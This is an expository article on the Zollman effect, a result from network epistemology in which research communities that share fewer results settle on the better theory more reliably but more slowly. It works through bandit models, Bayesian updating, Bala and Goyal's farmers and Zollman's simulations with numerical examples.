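# The Zollman effect: when less communication helps a research community find the better theory

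## The problem of dropping a good theory too early

The Zollman effect is a result in computer models of science. In some of these models, a community agrees on the better of two theories more often when its members see only part of one another's results than when everyone sees everything, but it takes longer to agree. The effect is named after Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, who described it in papers of 2007 and 2010. It belongs to network epistemology, the study of how the pattern of contacts among people affects what they come to believe.

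The Zollman effect reflects an older worry that scientists may abandon a sound idea because its early trials failed by chance. If every researcher hears of the failures at once and responds sensibly, they may all stop working on the idea, and then nobody produces the results that would have corrected the mistake.

### Kuhn's puzzle

In his 1970s essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn asked how scientists choose between an established theory and a new one. If there were a single correct method for weighing evidence, and all scientists applied it to the same evidence, they would reach the same verdict at the same time and all work on whichever theory looked best. Yet a new theory may need years of work before it looks best. Kuhn's example was Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy, which was no more accurate than Ptolemy's earth-centred system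 until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Kuhn wrote that if nobody had found other reasons to work on Copernicus's theory, it would never have been improved and might have been forgotten.

Kuhn's solution was to deny that there is a single correct method for choosing between theories. Scientists share criteria such as accuracy, simplicity and consistency with other accepted theories, but these criteria are imprecise and conflict with each other, so reasonable people can weigh them differently and support different theories.

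The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argued that the puzzle remains even where reasonable people would agree. He imagined the chemists of 1787 choosing between phlogiston, the old theory of burning, and the new chemistry of Antoine Lavoisier. At first the evidence supports phlogiston to degree 0.51 and the new chemistry to degree 0.49. Lavoisier then performs an experiment that reverses the two figures. Once the news spreads, every rational chemist in Europe changes sides. No chemist has made an error, but anyone in charge of the whole workforce would think it a poor use of people to have them all work on one theory when the evidence is so evenly balanced.

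One reply is that scientists can believe one theory while working on another, so they can agree on which theory is better and still divide their effort. Kitcher considered this reply and found it incomplete. A scientist who aims to hold true beliefs seems to have the same reason to work on the better-supported theory as to believe it, since work on a theory that is probably false will probably produce more false conclusions. She needs some further reason to work on the less-supported one.

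Kitcher proposed that the pursuit of credit could spread scientists across methods. If the scientists who use a successful method have equal chances of winning the prize for a discovery, some of them will have a better chance if they leave a crowded, promising method for a less promising one with fewer rivals. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, gave a related account of why science rewards only the first to make a discovery, arguing that this rule benefits society by spreading effort over research programmes.

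Zollman's answer does not rely on the prize. In his 2007 paper, *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, he objected that Kitcher's scientists serve the community by working on theories they think are wrong. Zollman's researchers always work on the theory they believe in, and they all reason by the same rule. They begin with different hunches, and they don't all change their minds together because they don't all see the same results.

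### Slot machines and drugs

Researchers model this predicament as a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces two machines that pay out at different, unknown rates, and he can learn about a machine only by playing it. Each option is called an arm, and in the scientific reading an arm is a theory, a method or an approach to research.

With each coin, the gambler can either exploit, by playing the machine that has done better so far, or explore, by playing the other machine to learn more about it. Exploring costs him money if the other machine is in fact worse. Exploiting too early may cost him far more, because he may spend the rest of the evening at the worse machine.

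Pure exploiting can leave a gambler stuck on the worse machine. Suppose machine A pays out 60% of the time and machine B 50%. The gambler tries each once and then always plays the one with the better average. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A fails on its first pull and B pays. A's average is then zero, and B's can never fall that low because B has paid once. So in one game out of five, he never plays A again after the first pull.

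The failure in this textbook case does not depend entirely on the very small first sample. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first general results on the failure of players who only exploit, and found failures across a wide range of short-sighted behaviour. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reports proofs that such failures still have a substantial probability when the player starts with many samples of each arm, and describes some chance of failure as typical for bandit problems.

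Medicine has the same problem with more at stake. A clinician with an old drug and a new one wants to find out which is better, but she also wants to give her current patient the better drug. *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* describes this as a conflict between "learning" and "earning". An ordinary randomised trial with two equal groups is designed only for learning, so if one drug is better, half the patients on average get the worse one. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, a statistician's memoir of the field, treats two-armed bandits as ideal models for clinical trials, but reports that clinical researchers strongly disagreed.

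Suppose now that the clinician has used the old drug for years and knows that it cures 50% of patients. The new drug cures either 60% or 40%, and she does not know which. This version is close to the one Zollman used in 2007.

### How a researcher changes her mind

The clinician's credence in the new drug is her degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that it is the better one. If her credence is *c*, she expects the new drug to cure a share 0.6*c* + 0.4(1 − *c*) = 0.4 + 0.2*c* of her patients. That is more than 0.5 exactly when *c* is more than 0.5. So if she cares only about the next patient, she prescribes the new drug when she thinks it is more likely than not to be better, and the old one otherwise.

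Myopic choice means always working on the theory one now thinks best, without considering what one could learn by trying the other. A myopic clinician with a credence of 0.48 won't try the new drug, while a more far-sighted one might still try it a few times, since the information could help hundreds of later patients. This picture of scientists is harsh, but it has some basis. A researcher who explores spends her own time, while everybody who reads her results benefits. In the later survey *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman therefore describes exploration as a kind of public good that individuals may undersupply.

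When a result comes in, the researchers in these models revise their credences by Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for learning from evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the credence in it divided by the credence against it, so a credence of 0.66 means odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or about 1.94. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if the new drug is better ÷ probability of the result if it is worse)

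Suppose the clinician has a credence of 0.66 that the new drug is better, gives it to one patient, and it fails. A failure has probability 0.4 if the new drug is the better one and 0.6 if it is the worse one. Her odds before the failure were 0.66/0.34, or about 1.94. She multiplies them by 0.4/0.6 and gets 1.29. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a credence, and 1.29/2.29 is about 0.56. She still favours the new drug, so she will try it again. A second failure brings the odds to 0.86 and the credence to 0.46, and she goes back to the old drug.

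Zollman's opening example uses the same probabilities. Four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, start with different credences in a new treatment, which is actually the better one. C and D favour it and test it, and both get results that count mildly against it. The table gives each researcher's credence afterwards, first if all four see both results and then if C and D do not see each other's.

| Researcher | Credence at the start | Works on | Credence if all see both results | Credence if C and D see only their own |
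|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | old treatment | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | old treatment | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | new treatment | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | new treatment | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If everyone sees everything, all four credences end below 0.5 and nobody tests the new treatment again. The bad luck this takes is not remarkable. Two independent misleading results, each with probability 0.4, occur together with probability 0.16. (For D's last figure Zollman's draft prints 0.5621, where the arithmetic gives 0.5641; nothing turns on the difference.)

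If D has not heard of C's result, she runs a second test. Another bad result would stop her too. But because the treatment is better, the next result has a 0.6 probability of being good, and a good result would return her to 0.66, where she began.

### Why nothing brings the theory back

Abandonment is the state in which nobody works on the better theory. In the drug example it is permanent, which follows from the odds form of Bayes' rule. Once all four researchers have returned to the old treatment, they produce results only about that treatment. It cures 50% of patients whether the new treatment is better or worse, so each cure or failure is equally likely in either case. The fraction in the rule is therefore 0.5/0.5, or 1, and multiplying by it leaves the odds unchanged. Even if the researchers treat ten thousand more patients and accurately record and publish every result, their credences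 in the new treatment will not change.

The mistake of wrongly favouring the new treatment does not last as wrongly dropping it can. People who favour the treatment will use it, and if it is really the worse one, its failures will lower their credence in it. If everyone wrongly drops it, they stop producing the evidence that could correct them.

Zollman named two features that make the trap possible. First, researchers get evidence about a theory only by pursuing it. If their beliefs had no influence on what evidence they received, they would keep getting results about the new treatment even after everyone had lost faith in it. Second, work on the old theory provides no evidence about the new one. If trials of the old treatment also provided evidence about the new one, a community that used only the old treatment could still discover its mistake.

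A story about premature agreement can easily lack one of these two features. Kitcher's fable of 1787 seems to lack the second, because Lavoisier's experiment changed the standing of both theories at once. Even if all chemists had adopted the new chemistry, the next experiment could have led them to return to the old one. Another of Kitcher's stories is closer to the trap. A community of chemists wants to find the structure of an important molecule, and they all use X-ray photographs because these give each chemist a better chance of success than building models does. In fact, only model-building will work. Their failures with X-rays might eventually discourage them, but would not directly test model-building.

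Dropping the better option too early is also a little easier to reverse with the slot machines than with the drugs. When nobody knows either machine's rate, a long losing streak at the favoured machine can push its estimate below that of the neglected one, and players then return to the neglected one. This couldn't happen in the example with one pull each, because the neglected machine's average was zero and the favoured machine's average couldn't fall below that. With larger first samples, it sometimes can. It can't happen with an old drug whose cure rate everyone already knows, because a run of failures wouldn't change their estimate.

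### Who sees whose results

In the case of the four researchers, the outcome depended on whether D saw C's result. To study this in general, the models represent researchers as points in a network. A line between two points, called a tie, means that those two researchers see each other's results. Each researcher also sees her own.

Three network shapes recur in this literature. In a complete network, every researcher is connected to every other. In a cycle, the researchers form a ring, and each is connected only to her two neighbors. A wheel is a cycle in which one researcher is also connected to all the others, like a field where everyone reads one laboratory's papers.

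A network's density is the number of ties it has divided by the number it could have. Among *n* researchers there could be *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ties, so ten researchers could have 45. The complete network has all 45 and a density of 1. The cycle has 10 ties and a density of about 0.22. The wheel adds seven ties to the cycle for its central member, giving it 17 ties and a density of about 0.38. In the 2007 simulations, sparser networks, meaning those with lower density, tended to be slower and more reliable.

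The four medical researchers can also be arranged in a ring. If C and D are on opposite sides, with A and B between them, neither sees the other's result, so D carries on, as in the last column of the table. If C and D are next to each other, D sees both bad results and stops, as she would in the complete network. Four people can form a ring in three different ways, and C and D are opposite in only one of them. Even in a community this small, having fewer ties helps only if C and D are not tied to each other.

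## Learning from neighbours and incomplete learning in economics

Economists were studying what they call incomplete learning three decades before Zollman applied the idea to science. They showed that someone who reasons correctly from all her evidence can still stop testing the better option forever, and so never find out that it is better. The early work concerned a single decision maker, usually a seller setting a price.

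### A seller who never finds the right price

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. She chooses from a finite list of prices, and each price is an arm of the bandit. Rothschild showed that even if she follows the best possible long-run plan, taking into account what she could learn from each price, she may never learn how demand depends on price. Trying another price costs her money now, and if she values later income less than present income, she may reasonably decide that what she would learn is not worth the cost.

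When the seller has a finite list of prices, any experiment requires jumping to a different price, so she can't make experiments arbitrarily cheap. *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run* (McLennan, 1984) removed this limit by letting the seller charge any price within a range. Learning could still fail, because there may be one price at which she learns nothing.

In an example from Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi's *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (2010), a seller knows that the chance of a sale at price *p* is either 1.4 − 0.9*p* or 0.8 − 0.3*p*. The best price is about 0.78 in the first case and 1.33 in the second. At a price of exactly 1, half the customers buy in both cases, so she learns nothing from their decisions about which case she is in. If she is myopic, she will charge exactly 1 when her credence in the second case is 2/3, and she will keep charging it forever.

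Her credence in the second case can end up at 2/3 even if it starts elsewhere. Suppose it starts at 0.8. If it falls towards 2/3, her price moves towards 1 and she learns less from each customer. With these numbers, no single sale or refusal can move her credence past 2/3, so it must eventually settle either there or at 1. As a Bayesian, she can't expect her credence to rise or fall on average, so the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, must average 0.8. She should therefore give probability 0.4 to settling at 1 and 0.6 to settling at 2/3. If the first case is true, she is certain to get stuck at 2/3.

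Harrison and colleagues note that companies commonly use variants of this myopic policy. They also show that a seller who always keeps some distance from the uninformative price learns the truth exponentially fast.

McLennan showed that even a seller who cares about the future may never learn the truth, and Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, extended the result to cases with more than two possibilities. Their proof covers learners who give the future a small enough weight. For a learner who values the future almost as much as the present, choosing a nearly uninformative price is generally a mistake. So incomplete learning can be rational in these pricing models, but only if the seller is fairly impatient.

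### Bala and Goyal's model

In *Learning from Neighbours* (1998), the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal put many myopic learners on a network. Their 1996 working paper, *Learning from Neighbors*, gives a simple example with two states of the world. An old technology pays off half the time in both states. A new one pays off with probability π > 1/2 in the good state and 1 − π in the bad state. With π = 0.6, this is the clinician's choice between the old drug and the new one. Bala and Goyal call the old technology the uninformative action and the new one the informative action.

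Bala and Goyal use farmers choosing a crop as one of their main illustrations. Each season a farmer plants whichever crop she thinks is better, sees her own and her neighbours' harvests, and updates her beliefs on all of them by Bayes' rule. Observation can be one-way, as when every farmer follows the results of a research station that does not follow theirs.

The farmers draw no inference from their neighbours' choices. If a neighbour had good harvests from the new crop and suddenly dropped it, a shrewd farmer would guess that he had seen it fail on farms she cannot see. The farmer in the model ignores the switch and counts only the harvests she sees. Bala and Goyal assumed this, and also that farmers are myopic, to keep the mathematics manageable, since fully rational farmers would be playing a complicated game against each other.

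Their first result is that in any connected society, where a chain of observation leads from each person to every other, everyone gets the same average payoff in the long run. A farmer who watches a neighbour plant a better crop season after season will eventually learn that it is better and switch, so she can't do worse than him forever. The same holds for each link in a chain, and chains run in both directions between any two people. If the crops differ in quality, everyone therefore ends up planting the same one, though it may not be the better one.

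Two equally good crops can coexist forever, but whether they do depends partly on the number of ties between people. Suppose each crop succeeds 60% of the time and two groups start out favouring different ones. If everyone sees everyone else in their own group, but only one tie joins the groups, both crops may survive permanently once each group has at least seven members. If everyone sees everyone in both groups, one crop is certain to take over. In simulations with 20 people, Bala and Goyal found that the chance of both crops surviving fell as they added ties between the groups.

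### Why an infinite line finds the truth

Now suppose the new crop is better, with π = 0.6, and infinitely many farmers live along a road, each seeing only the two farmers next to them. Bala and Goyal proved that the whole society settles on the new crop if enough farmers favour it at the start. The proof has three steps.

The first step is to show that one optimistic farmer has some chance of never giving up on the new crop. Each farmer's tally starts at zero, rises by one with each success and falls by one with each failure. Because successes are more common, the tally tends to rise, and it has a one-in-three chance of never falling below zero. The farmer sees three tallies, her own and her two neighbours'. The chance that none of them ever falls below zero is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/27. If that happens, a farmer who starts with a credence above 0.5 never has reason to stop. Her chance of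 persisting is higher than 1/27, since one neighbour's good luck can make up for another's bad luck, but the proof only needs it to be above some fixed positive number.

The second step uses the fact that farmers who live far enough apart have independent luck. Bala and Goyal call two farmers locally independent if their neighbourhoods don't overlap. On the road, farmers spaced three apart are locally independent of one another. The chance that 100 optimists spaced like this all give up is at most (26/27)^100, or about 0.023, and with infinitely many it is zero.

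So at least one farmer plants the new crop forever and collects unlimited evidence about it. Finally, by the equal-payoff result, if she does as well as anyone can in the long run, everyone connected to her must eventually do as well too.

In its general form, the theorem requires a connected society with infinitely many locally independent people, each of whom has no more than some fixed number of neighbours and starts with a high enough credence in the truth. In the two-crop example, any credence above 0.5 is high enough. Everyone else can have any finite number of neighbours. The condition on starting credences is mild, but it can't be dropped, because if every farmer began by favouring the old crop, nobody would ever plant the new one.

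### The royal family

Bala and Goyal then added five people whom everyone sees, and called them the royal family. Farmers still see their two neighbours, so nobody has lost any information. Suppose everyone starts with a credence between 0.5 and about 0.69 that the new crop is better, so they all plant it in the first season.

The new crop fails for all five members of the royal family with probability 0.4^5, or about 1%. In that case, every farmer sees those five failures and at most three successes, her own and her two neighbours', so she sees at least two more failures than successes. Each surplus failure multiplies her odds by 0.4/0.6, so her odds fall to at most 4/9 of what they were. Everyone started with a credence below 0.69, which means odds below about 2.25, so everyone's odds fall below 1. All the farmers therefore drop the new crop in the second season, and nobody ever plants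 it again.

This failure is strange because so much good evidence exists when it happens. Infinitely many farmers have just tried the new crop, and about 60% of them succeeded, but each farmer sees at most eight results, five of which are the same for everyone. If there were no royal family, a run of bad luck would affect one stretch of the road while optimists elsewhere carried on with the new crop. Because every farmer observes the royal family, no two farmers are locally independent, and the second step of the proof no longer works.

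The harm depends on everyone watching the family. Bala and Goyal note that if only the farmers on one half of the road watch the family, the society still learns the truth, even though the family has infinitely many followers. The farmers on the other half keep testing the crop, and their results eventually reach everyone.

Farmers can also learn which crop is better even when everyone sees the same family's results. This can happen if starting credences vary so widely that, for any level of confidence short of certainty, some farmer is at least that confident in the new crop. Bala and Goyal point out that a single enthusiast then does nearly all of the society's learning. It can also happen if a single harvest can provide evidence of any strength, as when yields follow a normal distribution. Among infinitely many suitable farmers, someone will then have a first harvest good enough to outweigh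 the family's bad news.

### Herds and free riders

Two other results in economics also describe sensible people who fail as a group, and they are easily confused with the Zollman effect. One is the information cascade, in which people see each other's choices but not the evidence behind them. Abhijit Banerjee described such cascades in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

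In his survey, Zollman explains cascades with a bag of marbles. Suppose the bag is either 60% red or 60% blue, with equal probability. People take turns to draw three marbles in private, put them back, and announce which colour they think is more common. You are fourth in line. The first three people have all said "red", and you draw two blue marbles and one red.

Your own draw puts the odds on red at 2 to 3. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, which has probability 0.648 if the bag is mostly red and 0.352 if it is mostly blue. Her announcement therefore multiplies your odds by 1.84, to about 1.23, so you already think red is more likely. The second person would have reasoned as you did and said "red" even with two blues and a red, so you learn only that she did not draw three blues. That multiplies the odds by 1.19, and the third announcement does the same. The odds are now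 about 1.75, so you say "red", and the people after you don't learn that you drew two blues.

After five announcements of "red", the sixth person will say "red" even if she draws three blues, and so will everyone after her. (In Zollman's informal telling, the third person would already say "red" whatever she drew, but with these proportions three blues would still change her mind.) If the bag is mostly blue, the first five people all say "red" with probability 0.13.

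The remedy for a cascade is more communication. People keep drawing marbles after the cascade has begun, and if they showed each other the marbles, the group would soon get the colour right. In the royal family example, people already show their results to everyone who is watching, but nobody is planting the new crop, so there are no new results.

The two models can both fail when evidence is limited in strength. Zollman notes that a group will eventually escape a wrong cascade if someone may receive a private signal strong enough to outweigh any number of announcements. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) showed that when agents plan ahead and their private signals are limited in strength, a network with a royal family can still fail to learn in some equilibria.

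In models of strategic experimentation, people share their evidence but leave the costly testing to others. The standard model is by Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris (1999), who gave several players the same bandit problem and let each learn from the others' trials.

In the drug example, suppose a clinician has a credence of 0.45 in the new drug and will treat three more patients after the present one. Trying the drug now lowers the present patient's chance of a cure by 0.01. If it works, she will switch to it, and that possibility raises each later patient's chance of a cure by about 0.005, for a total of 0.015. So she tries it. But if a colleague is about to run the same trial and will share the result, her own trial adds only about 0.0024 per later patient, or 0.0072 in total. This is less than the 0.01 lost, so she waits for the colleague's result, though he may be making the same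 calculation about her.

But Loertscher and McLennan point out that in Bolton and Harris's models, the presence of other experimenters can also make experimenting more rewarding. If an experimenter gets a good result with a drug, it may persuade others to test it too, and their results will be useful to her later.

The farmers in Bala and Goyal's model never free-ride, because they don't consider the future. A myopic community drops a good option because its members have come to think it is worse. Paying them for the value of their information would be a different remedy from changing what evidence they see.

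### Finite groups

The theorem's guarantee requires an infinite population. In a finite society where growing the old crop gives no information about the new one, some chance of failure always remains, since everyone might have bad luck at once. If ten farmers on a ring start with credences between 0.5 and 0.69, the new crop fails for all ten in the first season with probability 0.4^10, or about 1 in 10,000, in which case they all give it up. Many less extreme runs of bad luck can also make them give it up, so their total risk is higher, but the theorem does not give its size.

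In Bala and Goyal's simulations of rings without a royal family, the chance of failure fell rapidly as they added people. In a society of 100 with a royal family of one to ten members, the chance of failure could be as high as 0.2, and among small families it tended to rise with the family's size.

Bala and Goyal also simulated 400 farmers on a grid, only three of whom began by planting a slightly better new crop. By season 25, one of the three had given up after bad harvests, but the crop spread outwards from the other two. About 15% of farmers had adopted it by season 50, 41% by season 100 and nearly all by season 200. Local observation protected the crop from one farmer's bad luck, but it also kept most farmers planting the worse crop for a long time.

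In Bala and Goyal's royal family example, the farmers go wrong because they all see the same small sample, and it outweighs whatever each of them sees locally. More ties are not always worse. If infinitely many farmers tried the new crop and everyone could see every result, they would all know the truth after one season. Bala and Goyal's framework excludes this case because it allows each person only finitely many neighbours.

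In a group of ten, however, even the complete results from one season are a small sample. Zollman also pointed out that adding a royal family both increases the number of connections and gives some people far more influence than others. The infinite model does not show which of these changes harms learning, and he investigated this question, among others, in his simulations of small groups.

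## Zollman's 2007 model and the effect it found

Zollman simulated small groups on many networks to find out whether the royal family does harm because it adds ties or because it has unequal influence. His example of four medical researchers shows most of how the effect works.

### How one researcher can bring a treatment back

In that example, C and D test the better treatment and both get bad results. If all four researchers share their results with each other, nobody tests it again. If they share results only with their neighbors in a ring, with C and D on opposite sides, D keeps a credence of 0.56 and runs another test.

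Suppose each test treats one patient, who recovers with probability 0.6. D's neighbours, A and B, see her results, but C does not. Each success multiplies the odds of A, B and D by 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by 2/3. One failure would make D stop testing. B's credence has fallen to 0.30, and it takes three more successes than failures to raise it above 0.5, to 0.59. B then starts testing too. C is B's neighbour and has a credence of 0.41, so a single success from B raises it to 0.51. D's results can therefore bring C's credence back above 0.5, even though C never sees them.

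D will keep testing forever if, from now on, the failures she sees never outnumber the successes. With a success rate of 0.6, the chance of that is one in three, as it was for the farmers on Bala and Goyal's road. If she keeps testing, everyone connected to her eventually learns the truth. The ring therefore has at least a one-in-three chance of recovering from the two bad results, while the group that shares everything has no chance.

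### The rules of the simulation

In the full model, the old treatment cures half of all patients, and everyone knows this. The new one cures a share of either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, where ε is a small number that the researchers know. They don't know which of the two rates is the true one. The computer makes the new treatment the better one and then follows these steps:

1. Give each researcher a starting credence in the new treatment, drawn at random so that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
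2. Let each researcher choose the new treatment if her credence is above 0.5, and the old one otherwise.
3. Let each researcher treat a batch of *n* patients with her chosen treatment and count the cures.
4. Update each researcher's credence by Bayes' rule, using her own batch and those of her neighbours.
5. Repeat from step 2 until either everyone uses the old treatment, which counts as failure, or everyone's credence in the new one is above 0.9999, which counts as success.

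Zollman added the batch to Bala and Goyal's model, as O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) point out in *Scientific Polarization*. They compare small batches to studies with low statistical power, which are more likely to mislead. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017) gives Zollman's settings as batches of 1,000 patients and cure rates of 0.5 and 0.501. The new treatment therefore cures one extra patient in a thousand, which makes it very hard to tell which treatment is better.

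### How far a batch moves a researcher

Suppose a researcher sees *k* cures among *n* patients on the new treatment. If it is better, any particular sequence of *k* cures and *n* − *k* failures has probability (0.5 + ε)^*k* × (0.5 − ε)^(*n* − *k*). If it is worse, the two rates change places, and the probability is (0.5 − ε)^*k* × (0.5 + ε)^(*n* − *k*). Bayes' rule multiplies her odds by the first probability divided by the second. Writing *r* for (0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε), that fraction is *r*^*k* ÷ *r*^(*n* − *k*), so

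odds after the batch = odds before × *r*^(2*k* − *n*)

The exponent 2*k* − *n* is the number of cures minus the number of failures. If she sees several batches, she adds up their exponents, regardless of who treated the patients or in what order the results came in.

With Zollman's settings, *r* is about 1.004, so a single patient's outcome provides very little evidence. A batch of 1,000 patients contains 501 cures on average, but the number commonly varies by about 16 in either direction. About 46% of batches therefore contain more failures than cures, even though the treatment is better.

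Suppose a batch contains 480 cures, 40 fewer than the failures. About one batch in ten is at least this bad. Seeing this result multiplies a researcher's odds by 1.004^(−40), or about 0.85. A researcher with a credence of 0.51 falls to 0.47 and stops testing, while one with a credence of 0.66 falls only to 0.62 and keeps testing.

### What the simulations found

Zollman ran each network 10,000 times at each group size. At every size he tried, researchers in the cycle found the better treatment most often, followed by those in the wheel and then those in the complete network. With ten researchers, about 97% of runs succeeded in the cycle and about 89% in the complete network.

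This ordering suggests that the royal family's privileged position is not what does the harm. The wheel has one such privileged member at its centre, and giving everyone else the same ties turns it into the complete network, which does worse.

Three networks are a small sample, so Zollman also simulated every possible network of three to six researchers, again 10,000 times each. Six researchers can form 112 different connected networks. Among these, density predicted success better than any other common network measure, and denser networks did worse.

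The only other measure that significantly improved the prediction was the clustering coefficient, the degree to which a researcher's neighbours are also each other's neighbours. Networks with less clustering did better. This makes sense, because two neighbours who also see each other's data are likely to lose faith in a theory at the same time.

Success did not correlate with how unequally the ties were distributed. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) later found, using the same model, that inequality can still affect speed. It compared networks of 64 researchers, all with a density of about 0.03. Runs that ended in the truth took an average of about 69,000 rounds in a star, where one researcher is tied to all the others and they have no other ties. They took about 109,000 in a cycle and about 120,000 in two kinds of randomly built network.

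In some denser random networks, however, greater inequality in ties went with slower learning, though it explained only about 6% of the variation. Zollman's finding was about how often a network reaches the truth, so these results limit it without contradicting it.

### Why full sharing fails one time in nine

A short calculation explains the complete network's 89%. Since all the researchers see the same batches, each round multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so their ranking by confidence never changes. The one who started with the highest credence is the last to give up, and the community abandons the new treatment exactly when she does.

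To find her chance of giving up, consider her odds *against* the new treatment. Each patient recovers with probability 0.5 + ε, which divides those odds by *r*, or fails to recover with probability 0.5 − ε, which multiplies them by *r*. The average multiplier is

(0.5 + ε)/*r* + (0.5 − ε) × *r* = (0.5 − ε) + (0.5 + ε) = 1

So on average her odds against the treatment never change, however many patients she hears about. But the odds themselves must eventually either approach 0, as she becomes certain of the truth, or reach about 1, where she gives up. The average can stay the same only if her chance of giving up is about equal to her starting odds against the treatment. If her starting credence is 0.9, that chance is about 0.1/0.9, or one in nine.

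The highest of ten random starting credences is typically around 0.9. Averaging over all possible draws gives a failure rate of about 1/9, or 11%, which matches the simulations. For a complete network of *N* researchers, the same calculation gives about 1/(*N* − 1), which is slightly too high because the last bad batch usually carries the odds somewhat past 1. For 100 researchers it gives 1.0%, while Rosenstock and colleagues found 0.88% in their simulations.

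The calculation also shows that Zollman's threshold for success is safe. At a credence of 0.9999, the odds against the treatment are about 1 in 10,000, so a researcher who reaches that credence has at most roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever giving up on the treatment.

In a cycle, each researcher sees at most three batches of results per round, and researchers who are far apart see entirely different batches. Everyone gives up on the treatment only if unlucky results occur in several parts of the cycle, so the outcome doesn't depend on one researcher's credence in the same way.

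If ten researchers had no contact at all, each would have a chance of about 0.69 of ending up with the old treatment, either because she starts below 0.5 or because her own results later put her off. The chance that all ten end up there is 0.69^10, or about 0.03. So with probability 0.97, at least one keeps using the better treatment forever, but the others never hear about it. The cycle's success rate is about as high, and there the results eventually reach everyone. A sparse network must still be connected for the whole group to settle on the better treatment.

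Zollman looked for this difference by comparing 100 simulation runs of the complete six-person network with 100 of the most reliable six-person network, which is sparse. After a round in which the new treatment did worse than expected, four times as many people changed treatment in the complete network as in the sparse one. Zollman described the sparse network as having more "inertia".

He then looked at moments when only one person was still testing the new treatment. The complete network was almost three times as likely as the sparse one to have nobody testing it in the next round. Only one new batch arrives in either network, so the difference must come from what the researchers already believe. The last tester in a complete network has seen everyone's bad results, and her credence is close to 0.5. In the sparse network she has seen only some of them, so she can keep testing after another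 bad batch. A hundred runs is a small sample, but both figures fit the formula's predictions.

### The price in time

Sparse networks slow the spread of good results as well as bad ones. In Zollman's simulations, the complete network was much faster than the cycle, and the wheel was in between. As he added researchers, complete networks became faster because everyone had more data in each round, while cycles and wheels became slower because information had further to travel.

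Among the six-person networks, success rates ranged from about 0.8 to 0.9 and average times to success from about 200 to 1,400 rounds. Four of the five most reliable networks were so sparse that removing any one tie would have split them in two. The five fastest were complete or missing at most three ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) notes that when communication is slow, most of a community may miss an important insight for a long time.

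The gain in reliability from less communication is sometimes too small to justify the extra time. Rosenstock and colleagues found that in a community of 100 researchers, the complete network succeeded 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle succeeded every time but took 1,977 rounds.

Zollman thought that the right balance between speed and reliability depends on the circumstances. With ten researchers, choosing the cycle raises the probability that the community permanently adopts the better treatment by 8 percentage points, but the community may go without that treatment during the cycle's extra delay. The gain makes up for the loss once the treatment has been in use for about twelve times as long as the delay, or sooner if some researchers were already using it in the meantime. The cycle may therefore be the better choice for a treatment that doctors will use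 for a century, but not for one that they will replace in a few years.

### Why the mistake goes only one way

All these success rates come from runs in which the new treatment is better. If the old one is better, everyone in any connected network ends up using it, and the network's structure affects only how long this takes. Anyone who wrongly favours the new treatment keeps testing it and eventually learns that it is worse.

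A reader of *Comment on "Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization"*, a blog post that rebuilds a related model in Python, found the same asymmetry. The reader changed the code so that the simulated researchers estimated the new option's success rate, and their final estimates were all at or below the true rate.

As Zollman noted, this makes sparse networks less attractive than their success rates suggest. If only half of new treatments are improvements, the cycle's 8-point advantage applies in only half of cases, so it is worth 4 points overall. But the cycle is slower in every case, including those where a complete network would have dropped a bad treatment just as reliably and much sooner.

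### Taking the assumptions away

One way to check this explanation is to remove its assumptions one at a time and see whether the sparse network keeps its advantage.

In the model, the researchers get evidence about the new treatment only by using it. Suppose instead that a public registry reports one patient on the new treatment every round, whatever the researchers believe. In the group of four that shared everything, the first cure in the registry would raise D from 0.46 back to 0.56, and she would start testing again. No series of bad results could then end the inquiry permanently, and extra ties would only speed it up. Zollman's later survey of the field draws the same distinction between models in which people must search for information and models in which they receive it without searching.

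Results from the old treatment also provide no evidence about the new one. Suppose instead that both drugs acted on the same process, and that the old treatment cured 51% of patients if the new one was better and 49% if it was worse. If the new one was better, ten thousand patients on the old treatment would typically include 200 more cures than failures. By the updating formula, with 0.51/0.49 as *r*, that would multiply everyone's odds that the new treatment is better by about 3,000. A community that had wrongly dropped the new treatment would soon return to it.

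The sparse network's protection against misleading batches also matters little if such batches are very rare. If the new treatment cured 60% of patients, fewer than one in a billion batches of 1,000 patients would contain more failures than cures. Zollman stated in a footnote that the ranking of the cycle, the wheel and the complete network stays the same at any setting of the model. Rosenstock and colleagues corrected this. They never saw the ranking reverse, but at many settings they could detect no difference between the cycle and the complete network.

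Different starting credences matter most in the complete network, where they are the only source of disagreement. If all ten researchers started at 0.66, they would see the same results and change their minds in the same round. Their chance of dropping the better treatment could be as high as 0.34/0.66, or 52%, compared with 11% when their starting credences vary. In a cycle, they would soon disagree anyway because they would see different results.

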